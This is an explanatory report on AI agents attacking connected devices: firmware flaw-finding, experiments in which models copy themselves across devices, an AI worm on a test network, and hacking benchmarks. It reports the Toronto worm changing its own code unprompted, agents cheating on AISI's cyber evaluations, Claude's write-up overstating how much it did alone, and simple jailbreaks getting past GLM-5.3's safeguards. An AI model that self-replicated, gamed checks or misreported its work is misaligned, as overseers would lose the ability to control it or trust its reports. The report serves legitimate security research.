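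A more realistic test may be on the way. *ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to have agents attack a small smart-home network with a camera, a smart plug and a gateway. All three devices will have known flaws, and the attacker will start with access to the network. The experiments were still under way when the paper appeared in November 2026, so there are no results yet. The user will also have to give the system the model and software version of every device, which an intruder would usually have to find out.

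### Unknown flaws in real firmware

FirmAgent, a system from Ji and colleagues that combines fuzzing with a language model, searched the firmware of real products without a list of flaws to look for. It found 182 flaws in 14 firmware images from seven manufacturers, and 140 of them were previously unknown. Seventeen had received public catalogue numbers by the time of the paper.

The researchers ran four other tools on the same images:

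| Tool | Alerts | Confirmed flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmTaint | 27 | 10 | 63% |
| HermeScan | 215 | 71 | 67% |
| Greenhouse | 20 | 8 | 60% |
| Hy-FirmFuzz | 13 | 13 | 0% |
| FirmAgent | 200 | 182 | 9% |

The false-alarm rate alone is not enough to rank the tools. Hy-FirmFuzz raised no false alarms but found only 13 flaws, because it tested only functions that appear in a device's web pages, and much of the firmware cannot be reached from those pages. FirmAgent found every flaw the other tools found and many more.

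We can't calculate a success rate for FirmAgent like the 95% in *VEXAIoT* because nobody knows how many flaws the 14 images contain. Researchers can measure what share of its alerts are real, but they can't tell what share of the real flaws it missed. FirmAgent found everything the other tools found, which is reassuring, but all five tools could have missed the same flaw.

These results came from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, so finding the flaws did not require one of the latest models. The model relied on a good deal of surrounding software, and people first had to operate each device's web interface to record some normal traffic. Ji and colleagues say their emulation tool often fails, especially on newer firmware, so the results may apply better to older products.

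All 18 false alarms involved memory errors. The model misjudged whether an input could overflow the space set aside for it, sometimes because the relevant information lay outside the code it was reading. The model also cleaned up the decompiled code first and rechecked its own alerts later. Without these two steps, the system raised 60 false alarms and missed ten real flaws that it had otherwise found.

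FirmAgent's false-alarm rate of 9% is well below that of the agents Zhang and colleagues used, though the two systems worked on different firmware.

FirmAgent also wrote a test input for each alert, which the researchers tried on physical devices. Of the 182 inputs for real flaws, 167 worked unchanged. FirmAgent had correctly identified the flaw in the other 15 cases too, but a person had to adjust the input before it worked, which could take expert knowledge. Most of these inputs had failed because the model wrongly predicted what a particular device would accept.

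### Confirming that a flaw is real

An agent can also be wrong about a flaw for good reasons. In the Bluetooth case from Bajaj and colleagues, described in the first section, a programmer had written beside the blank encryption keys that they were a temporary measure to silence a warning. This looked like a careless mistake that had reached customers, and rereading the same lines would only have strengthened that impression. The agent learned it was wrong only from the device's actual traffic, which was unencrypted.

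The agent devised the checks itself after the researchers asked for them. Its report had described the wrong problem, so a manufacturer who acted on it would have repaired code that wasn't running. Although the agent withdrew the claim, the Bluetooth connection may still have been insecure, because it sent data unencrypted.

Bajaj and colleagues don't say how many firmware flaws their agents proposed or how many proved real, because manufacturers are still dealing with the findings. The Bluetooth case is therefore a single example that can't show how often the agents' proposals are correct. They do say that most of the flaws their agents suggested in Windows drivers were false alarms, and that a person still had to sort through the suggestions.

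Running an attack does not always show whether a reported flaw is real, either. The same team's agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, and they had demonstrated each one on their own copy of the application. A further round of checking by agents removed about half of the reports, and people still found many false alarms among the rest. Some attacks worked only in the test setup. Others did what the agent said but broke no rule. For example, one agent warned that a user could see another user's data, but the application was supposed to give both users access to it.

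Results from emulated devices may also not carry over to real ones. Shen and colleagues' checks for known flaws returned 408 positive results, of which people confirmed 193 by hand. Shen and colleagues don't say whether the others were false or just unconfirmed. Of the confirmed results, 163 concerned logins, and the login checks mainly tried default passwords. Emulated firmware generally starts with its factory settings, but the owner of a real router may have changed the password.

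Some of this checking could be automated. In *APIOT*, every run without the harness rules included at least one attack whose effect the agent did not immediately check, and a rule can require that check without a person asking. This works well for simple checks, such as whether a device has crashed. A rule written in advance is much less likely to cover whether a blank key is ever used, or whether two people are meant to see the same data, because the answers depend on how the product works in practice.

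## Small models on 55-dollar television boxes

None of the agents described so far copied itself onto a device it had broken into. Doing so would make the attack a worm, the last step on the ladder in the first section. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be only months away from copying themselves onto cheap connected products such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. Both are researchers at Anthropic, which published their work on October 12.

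A model's size affects who can stop it. Some of the largest models probably have more than 5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and need a data centre, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Small open-weight models may have only a few billion parameters, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, points out that no company controls where they run. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and fails on a device its author did not prepare for. A worm that carried a small model might adapt its attack to an unfamiliar device, and it would not need any company's AI service.

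Zhou and Freeman did not build that worm. They tested parts of the problem in separate experiments, with different models and different hardware:

| Task | Who or what did it | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a small model on an unfamiliar machine | Qwen3.5-9B | Nine types | Worked on eight |
| Run a 26-billion-parameter model on cheap boxes | The researchers | 15 Android TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
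| Copy a worm and a model across a network | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Eight emulated Android devices | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

### Installing a model on an unfamiliar machine

A worm that depends on a model has to get one running on the machines it infects, which differ in processor, memory and software. In the first experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, installed another small model on eight of the nine types of hardware it tried. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, names three of them: an Apple computer, a machine with a powerful gaming graphics card, and a small Nvidia board. All three are better suited than a television box to running a model.

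Attempts succeeded on eight types of hardware, but Nolan reports that small models completed the set-up task only 45% of the time in the first generation. The rate rose to as much as 84% when they left notes for later copies of themselves. A worm could therefore get better at installing itself as it spread, because later copies would start with what earlier ones had learned.

### Fifteen boxes running one model

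The researchers ran the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, on television boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model, so they divided it among 15 boxes, which cost about $825 in total. The researchers set this up themselves, and no agent broke into the boxes or installed anything on them.

The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes. An agent uses many thousands of tokens on a task because it must read each result and write out its next step. 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, puts the time for installing a model on one new machine at 71 to 150 hours, or about three to six days. At 0.39 tokens per second, that implies between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens.

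In practice the boxes might be slower still. All 15 were on one local network, according to 华尔街见闻. Few homes have 15 television boxes, so a hijacked group would usually have to span several homes and exchange data over the internet, which would probably add delays.

虎嗅网 reports that two million boxes, roughly the size of the Kimwolf botnet, would together match only about 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips common in data centres. 华尔街见闻 gives their total output as 80,000 tokens per second, but 133,000 groups of boxes producing 0.39 tokens per second each would manage about 52,000. Either way, a criminal who only wanted to run a model would do better to rent chips, so the boxes would appeal mainly to someone who wanted a model that nobody could switch off.

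### Copying across eight emulated devices

For the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman built a firewalled network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They planted a worm on one computer and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the other. Smaller models could do individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

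Five trials are enough to show that GLM-5.2 can do this, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. A system with a 50% success rate would succeed in at least four of five trials about 19% of the time.

GLM-5.2 directed the work from a separate server because the emulated devices were too small to run it. Instead of copying itself, it installed a much weaker model on each infected device, one with 8 billion parameters according to 华尔街见闻. The experiment gives no reason to think that the installed model could have continued the work by itself, and the failures of the other small models suggest that it could not.

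The most alarming part of Zhou and Freeman's warning is that a worm of this kind would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off. The worm they tested did have one, since turning off GLM-5.2's server would have left the infected devices without direction. The warning is about a future worm, in which a small model on the devices does everything GLM-5.2 did from the server.

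### The critics and what the researchers concede

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, disputed the study's headline claim. The Dispute Index, a site that tracks public disputes, summarises his view as no self-replication, no hacking and no agency in *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections.

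Zhou and Freeman had already disclosed most of these facts. They wrote in their post that the directing model ran elsewhere, and that the result is an upper bound on what would happen in the real world because the emulated devices had an open connection without a login. The two sides mostly agree about what happened in the experiments but disagree about whether it justifies the warning.

Kurtzer is right that the study included no hacking. The worm's spread through eight unprotected devices doesn't show that it could break into a protected one. Some cheap products are unprotected, as Schlarp's key light was, but a whole network of unprotected devices that can all reach one another is an unusually easy target. A worm moving from one home to the next would also have to get past their routers.

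华尔街见闻 treats breaking in as the part AI has already mastered, and cites ExploitBench among its evidence. The benchmark supports that claim much less for freely available models, because only one of the public models that Lee and Brumley tested got beyond crashing Chrome's engine. A neglected television box is far easier to break into than Chrome, but a small model would still have to find a way in.

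The study gives no evidence that a model would decide to spread on its own, so his complaint about agency is relevant to concerns about AI systems escaping human control. It matters less for criminal misuse, because a criminal would tell the worm to spread, as the researchers did.

Kurtzer is right about self-replication if the term means that a model makes a working copy of itself that can do the same. GLM-5.2 copied a different model. The study's title also refers to replication "without access to a datacenter", but the only complete copying cycle took place on cloud computers.

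The narrower findings hold despite these objections. A 9-billion-parameter model can install another model on most of the hardware it was given. Cheap television boxes can together run a fairly capable model, though very slowly. A larger open-weight model can direct the whole process of copying and installing models across unprotected devices, which is harder than doing each part separately. No experiment had a small model do all of this from the boxes, so that part of the warning is a prediction.

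Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give their models away, so it has some commercial interest in warning about open-weight models. But its researchers published the limitations that critics used against them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, which seems sensible.

### A worm that had to break in

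Bonifacic (2026) points out in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the threat was not entirely new in October. Four months earlier, a team led from the University of Toronto had tested an AI worm that did have to break in to machines. The team released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*).

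The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre graphics processor, or GPU. The worm started on a single machine with no information about the others or their weaknesses. Once a run began, it had to find a flaw in each target, use that flaw to gain full control, and then install and start another copy of the agent, all without human intervention.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each. On average it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (61.8%). Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the share of identified flaws it exploited.

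The worm succeeded in only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine. In most of the failures, it had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. It got much further than that rate suggests because when one copy failed on a difficult machine, other copies tried again later, and each might take a different approach. A company that blocked several attacks would therefore not necessarily be safe from the next.

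The worm could also use flaws disclosed after its model was trained. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and let the worm look up published information about those flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). The 2017 worm WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers using a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier. If worms can use a flaw within days of its disclosure, organisations that take months to install updates will be in more danger.

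These results answer Kurtzer's objection about hacking better than Anthropic's experiment does, but Guan and colleagues made the network easy to attack in other ways. They planted at least one flaw in every machine, and no machine ran antivirus or other active defences. Many machines on a real network would have no usable flaw, and the study did not test whether the worm could find the few vulnerable ones or avoid setting off an alarm while it searched.

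### How much the worm did for itself

Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to its harness. Small models forget what they have learned, repeat failed attacks and make mistakes in code. The harness divided the job into stages, kept a record of findings, supplied relevant technical information and made the model drop approaches that had stopped working. The researchers also wrote tools for copying and starting the worm, because the model kept making errors when it did this alone. With these tools, copying worked on 88% of the machines the worm had taken over.

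During copying, the model therefore mostly dealt with problems that the tools could not handle. That is still useful on a network with many kinds of computer, but the people who built the harness had to do much of the work. An attacker would have to build something similar before releasing a worm. Anthropic's first experiment is better evidence that a small model can do the installation itself.

The Toronto worm also depended on large processors. It could infect a connected device, but the device then had to send its prompts to a machine with a GPU. Cheap devices can therefore help a worm spread without running a model themselves, which avoids the 43-minute wait for 1,000 tokens, but only while the worm can reach suitable processors.

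In the main runs, the researchers' shared pool of GPUs processed all those questions. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Guan and colleagues describe self-sustaining AI threats as "no longer theoretical". They demonstrated each part separately, but did not run a single experiment in which the worm spread across the whole network using only processors it had captured.

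### Containment and withheld details

On several occasions the worm changed its own code after an attack or copying attempt failed, although nobody had told it to. The researchers therefore could not rely on safety controls inside the machines it occupied, since the worm might alter those too.

The researchers put the controls in the systems that ran the virtual machines, where the worm had no access. The controls blocked outgoing traffic by default and gave the worm a stored collection of software instead of internet access. Another check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test environment, and a monitoring program restored the restrictions if something disrupted them. The worm could have altered its own logs, so the researchers confirmed each infection by examining the machine directly.

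The paper leaves out important parts of the agent's design, its tools and how it copied itself. Guan and colleagues also chose not to add features that would help the worm hide or make it hard to remove. They consulted the university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before publishing. They plan to release the test network, and they are working with the university on a way to vet researchers who want access to the worm itself.

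These restrictions make the results harder for outsiders to reproduce, but the paper reports how many attempts failed and why, which is enough to show that the worm was persistent and often clumsy. Defenders will be able to use the test network without the worm, for example to test a new detection tool against other attacks.

### How fast a worm could spread

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm based on small models to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. That is consistent with the television boxes, which would need three to six days to install a model on one new machine.

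Even slow doubling can produce a large number of boxes. If each group of 15 boxes could recruit another group in the time the boxes need for one installation, and every attempt worked, growing from one group to two million boxes would take 17 doublings, or between 7 and 15 weeks. If only 45% of attempts worked, as in the first generation of the set-up test, each round would add 45% instead of 100%, and the same growth would take 32 rounds, or roughly three to six and a half months.

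Even these estimates assume a favorable case for the worm, in which it never runs out of vulnerable boxes it can reach. The Toronto worm spread at a fairly constant pace at first, rather than doubling at a steady rate, and then slowed as the easy targets ran out. It averaged about three new machines a day over the week. Guan and colleagues warn that their shared GPUs may have made it faster than a real worm would be. A network of 33 machines is too small to show much about growth on the internet, but it does show how difficult targets can slow a worm.

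WannaCry, by comparison, reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days. It carried a ready-made attack, so it needed no time for planning. Conventional worms will therefore probably remain the better choice for an attacker who knows of a flaw shared by many devices. An AI worm is more useful where devices differ and no single attack works on all of them.

A slow worm gives defenders time to study it, and it might also be easy to notice. At half a byte per parameter, a 26-billion-parameter model takes up about 13 gigabytes, and boxes that shared such a model would have to exchange data constantly. An internet provider could notice the unexpected traffic from a customer's television box, although it might not recognise the cause. The owner might notice that the box had become too slow to play a film.

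Removing the worm would be harder than noticing it. Fixing one flaw stops a conventional worm that relies on it, but an AI worm could look for another. Many owners of unbranded boxes would have no update to install and no manufacturer to contact for help. If the worm no longer needed a central server, the authorities could not end the outbreak by seizing one, and other infected devices could reinfect those that had been cleaned.

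### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2's ability to complete the copying cycle by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate. According to 虎嗅网, they used ECI, a general index of AI capability, on which open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters have gained about 13.7 points a year, and calculated when that trend would reach GLM-5.2's level.

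Past progress makes this plausible. The UK's AI Security Institute earlier tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks an AI system would need to perform to replicate itself. None could do every part, and they had particular trouble copying themselves to new machines and keeping access to those machines. An open-weight model has since completed a simplified version of the whole replication cycle.

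A small model could still reach the threshold on the index and fail at copying. The index measures general capability, whereas the copying cycle requires a long series of steps that depend on one another. In the industrial-device tests by ElZemity and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reliably carried out the simple attack but never completed the longer one. The AI Security Institute does not claim that succeeding at all the separate tasks would guarantee successful replication.

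There is some more direct evidence that models of this size can manage the sequence on better hardware. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that in a May 2026 test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre GPU, broke into a machine and set up a working copy of itself there in up to 33% of attempts.

The forecast could therefore come true without producing a worm that runs on television boxes. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 could direct the copying from a server. To direct it from the boxes, the model would also have to work at about 0.39 tokens per second and keep going when an owner switched off a box. Zhou and Freeman allow for such a gap when they write that small replicators "may be possible soon after" models reach the threshold. A convincing test would run the directing model on the cheap devices themselves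 and give the targets at least basic security.

Larger open-weight models are a more immediate concern. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, another Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, can build complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. GLM-5.3 will not fit on a television box, but an attacker could run it on a server without waiting for small models to improve. Like many botnets, such an attack would have a server that investigators could find and shut down.

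## What the cases show about hacking ability in general

The cases so far range from a person using an AI assistant to study a camera to a worm copying itself across unprotected devices. The step numbers below refer to the ladder in the first section, which runs from operating a device as intended (1) to spreading unaided (6). Prices are included where the accounts give them.

| Target and price | What the agent had | What people did | Highest step | Count of failures |
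|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android projector, about $35 | Decompiled apps, root access | Found and stopped the suspicious traffic first | 2: analysed the apps | None |
| Apple AirPort routers | Earlier notes on the protocol, Apple's program, real routers | Worked through Apple's menus, reset routers, checked results | 2: replaced Apple's program | Examples, but no rate |
| Firmware from 14 products | Firmware running in an emulator, recorded traffic | Operated the web interfaces, checked findings on devices | 3: found 182 real flaws | 18 false alarms in 200 alerts; missed flaws unknown |
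| Tapo C200 camera, under €20 | Firmware, a decompiler | Led the analysis and tested the flaws | 4: crashed the camera | None |
| Samsung television | Foothold, source code, the television itself | Broke into the browser, then corrected the agent | 4: root access | None |
| ESP32 chip, a few dollars | A known attack to reproduce | Unclear | 4: bypassed secure boot | None |
| Five computer peripherals | Firmware, update programs, the connected devices | Sent 98 prompts, chose the goals | 4: altered firmware on two devices | None |
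| IoTGoat and Metasploitable2, training software | Tools, published exploits | Set the tasks | 4: repeated 13 known attacks | 13 of 260 runs |
| Emulated industrial controllers | Tools for network messages, sometimes hints | Set the tasks, built the harness | 4: crashed or disrupted devices | 32 of 290 runs |
| DJI Romo vacuum, up to about $2,000 | The owner's vacuum and its app | Unclear how the work was divided | 5: reached thousands of other vacuums | None |
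| Eight emulated Android devices | Open access to every device | Built and planted the worm | 6, without breaking in | 1 of 5 trials incomplete |
| 33 virtual machines at the University of Toronto | One infected machine, a harness | Built the harness and copying tools | 6, on an isolated network | 56% of attempts to exploit a machine |

How far an agent got depended mostly on what protected the target and what the agent's user wanted, and little on the device's price. The projector's owner only wanted to know what its apps were doing, so the agent had no reason to go past step 2. The vacuum cost far more than the projector, but a fault on the manufacturer's server exposed thousands of other vacuums.

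Agents needed the least help when the flaws were planted or the target had no defenses. On real products, people usually chose the direction, handled the hardware or caught the agents' mistakes. The Elgato capture card was an exception, but its updates were unprotected.

Counts of agents' failures come mainly from tests on emulated or virtual machines. No case combines a real product, an agent working alone and a complete count of its failures.

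### Success stories and success rates

An invented example shows how little an account that leaves out failures reveals about an agent's success rate.

Suppose a blogger gives an agent ten cheap devices to break into. The agent's true success rate is either 60% or 10%, and the attempts are independent. The blogger publishes a post if at least one attempt works and never mentions the failures. If the success rate is *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 0.9999 for a rate of 60% and 0.651 for a rate of 10%. The post is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 61%.

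Now suppose the blogger describes the best break-in in the same words but also reports all ten attempts, six of which worked. The probability of six successes is 210 × *p*⁶ × (1 − *p*)⁴, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six devices out of ten. It is 0.251 for the higher rate and 0.000138 for the lower one, a ratio of about 1,800 to 1, so the same reader should now be more than 99.9% confident in the higher rate.

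More successes don't solve the problem if the number of attempts is still unknown. If a blogger tried only five devices and hacked all five, the result favours the higher rate by 7,776 to 1. If the blogger tried fifty and would have published as long as at least five worked, the ratio falls to about 1.8 to 1. Schlarp's five peripherals are probably closer to the first case, because he says he picked what was within reach, but he doesn't say whether he listed every device he tried.

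Even a collection of honest posts would overstate the success rate, because owners whose agents got nowhere seldom write one.

One confirmed success is enough to show that something is possible. The root access that Phan reports on the Samsung television therefore shows that agents can do this kind of hacking, even if he left out many failed sessions.

Professional research has a similar problem. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, argues that one-off discoveries are hard to compare between models because they depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck. This applies even when the flaws are real and serious.

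Failure counts are useful only if the scoring is correct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds a shortcut to the answer can get credit for an attack it never carried out, so researchers have to check what it did as well as its result.

### Skills that carry over

The argument for generalising from cheap devices is that the agents used skills that work on almost any software. They read compiled code, formed hypotheses about it and corrected themselves when a test failed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If AISI is right, the ability is unlikely to be limited to cameras and microphones.

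Trends in hacking and programming fit this view. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long an expert would need for each hacking task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Software engineering results from METR, an evaluation group, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted.

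The match in rates is only suggestive, since two separate skills could improve at similar rates. AISI also had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and few measurements of how long real experts took on them.

AI models are also quickly getting better at reading code without the manufacturer's source. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out the logic of a compiled program. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the benchmark's tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This skill is close to what Margaritelli needed when he renamed functions in the Tapo firmware, and it isn't limited to cheap products.

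But a model can read code well and still be unable to attack it. Kimi K3 matched the best human analysts on both small programs in the comparison by Doria and colleagues. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its US counterpart CAISI tested the same model on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

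This difference can be hard to see on a cheap device. For example, once Claude understood how the Insta360 webcam checked its firmware, there was little protection left to defeat.

### An encrypted image from SonicWall

Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude* describes in full the SonicWall test mentioned earlier, which involved harder reverse engineering. SonicWall's encryption had resisted casual inspection for years. Bishop Fox ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code with a decompiler and gave it a one-line instruction to decrypt a firmware image.

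The researchers also provided a decrypted file system from a different version of the same product. The encrypted image would not have been enough without the keys and decryption software in that file system. Bishop Fox considers the set-up realistic because a determined attacker would try to obtain such a file system early on.

Claude did most of the work by itself, including what Bishop Fox considered the hardest mathematics. It got stuck twice. The first time, it kept trying to recreate part of the manufacturer's software until the researchers suggested a different approach. The second time, they asked whether it had tried other versions of a particular setting. Bishop Fox thinks Claude could have found the right one by trying the few common options.

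The firm judged Claude to have "senior-level skill, junior-level autonomy". Claude had the technical knowledge that a junior researcher is still learning, but it needed supervision because it could follow a wrong approach with complete confidence and did not reliably recognise when it was stuck. It had shown the same weakness in Schlarp's earlier touchscreen project.

Bishop Fox's account also shows how easily a report can understate the human contribution. The firm describes two human interventions, but its conclusions mention only one question. Claude's write-up, which the firm published alongside its analysis, presents the first change of approach as Claude's idea. An agent's report on its own project may overstate how much the agent did alone.

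The test also shows that an expert with an agent can do much longer jobs than the agent's unaided score suggests. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5, with a limited number of tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The SonicWall job had taken a senior researcher several days. Bishop Fox could use Claude for a job that long because the firm needed only one success, gave Claude useful material and redirected it when it stalled.

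Bishop Fox already knew that the encryption could be broken, so nobody had to decide whether the work was worth continuing. In original research there may be no way to succeed, and Claude's difficulty in recognising a dead end would be a bigger problem.

### Better-protected targets

Cheap devices are badly protected, so results from hacking them may not generalise to other systems. Irregular designed its FrontierCyber benchmark to test agents on real systems, including phones, routers, databases and browsers, with realistic defences. The testers plant no flaws and suggest no route of attack. Each model starts with the same access and the same goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves success by recovering a hidden value.

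Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study carried out with OpenAI, compares two models on the same 226 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

These results come closer than any of the device cases to a count of failures on real products. They also show that agents can exploit more than neglected devices. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a widely used database and exploited it to run its own code on the server. It also found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them on an up-to-date phone.

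Even so, the agent failed on 140 of the 226 challenges. Both models also did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a rough guide at best. Irregular assigns them before any model attempts the challenges, and acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong. The benchmark does not yet include the small embedded devices and peripherals that featured in most of the earlier cases, but Irregular plans to add them.

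Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's own assessment, in *Path to Astra* (2026), sounds more alarming. The company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

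OpenAI based this partly on expert-led assessments in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The model also went from an ordinary user account to root access on a hardened operating system. Irregular describes a browser attack too, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which confines a compromised browser, for that challenge.

Much of the disagreement between OpenAI's and Irregular's results may come from differences in their tests. OpenAI doesn't say how much its experts did or how many attempts failed, and the SonicWall test shows how much a few interventions can matter. Irregular's results are the better guide to what the model does alone from a fixed starting point, while OpenAI's show what is possible when experts choose the targets and lead the assessment.

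Both sets of results make the older evidence out of date. In May, the best model could exploit only 18 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the benchmark. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws during training, so it also tested the model on 20 serious flaws in the same engine that had been made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws during the tests.

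How many flaws an agent finds depends heavily on how thoroughly other people have already searched the code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses Mythos Preview's examination of curl, a data-transfer program whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. FirmAgent, running on a much older open-weight model, found an average of 13 real flaws per firmware image. The two counts come from different methods, but the targets must account for much of a difference that large.

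Epoch AI raises a related doubt about whether Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors at finding flaws. After companies got access to the model, the number of serious flaws they recorded across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending much more on looking for flaws. Epoch AI thinks the evidence of improvement is clearer for writing exploits.

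The same caution applies to cheap devices that nobody had thought worth an expert's time. If an agent finds a flaw in one, that may show only that nobody had looked before.

### Targets an attacker cannot buy

Owning the device helped in most of the cases, but this advantage is not limited to cheap products. Anyone can install Chrome or run a copy of a popular database, and a serious attacker can afford a phone. FrontierCyber relies on racks of devices that researchers can reset.

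Unlike with a consumer device, an attacker can't buy a copy of a company's internal network, and the arrangement of its accounts and permissions matters as much as flaws in any one product. AISI tests attacks on such networks using The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, a simulated network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps of The Last Ones. Kimi K3 averaged 17 and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while GLM-5.2, the model that directed Anthropic's worm, averaged 11. The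 Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first and Claude Mythos 5 second.

These attacks are much longer than most of the device projects, and they require an agent to use what it learns on one machine against the next, so they are good evidence that the ability extends beyond single devices. But every attempt starts with access to the network, so the tests, like Calif's television experiment, don't measure whether an agent can break in. The designers also built an attack route into the networks, and nobody is defending them.

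AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was larger on the simulated networks than on short tasks. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

AISI also tested agents on a copy of a real network, rather than one designed for an exercise. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff tested several models on a copy of the institute's own cloud research platform, with the same defences as the original. The attacking agent started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in model use. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route.

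This is better evidence of transfer than the simulated networks, because the flaw was a real mistake in a system that its owners were trying to protect. However, the agent started with a legitimate account, and a security researcher approved each action in some of the work. When AISI asked models to look for flaws in the source code alone, they reported many serious problems that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports.

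### Whether anyone notices

On a monitored network, the trial and error that makes agents effective can also give them away.

In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced system detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take over login credentials. AISI doesn't report whether a person responding to those warnings could have stopped the attack in time.

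AI agents also seem to be improving more slowly at hiding from defenders than at breaking in, which suggests that hacking skills don't all improve together. On Irregular's short evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra did better than Sol on every other part of the evaluation. But the short tests include only 22 challenges across three areas, so the evasion result is based on a small number of tasks.

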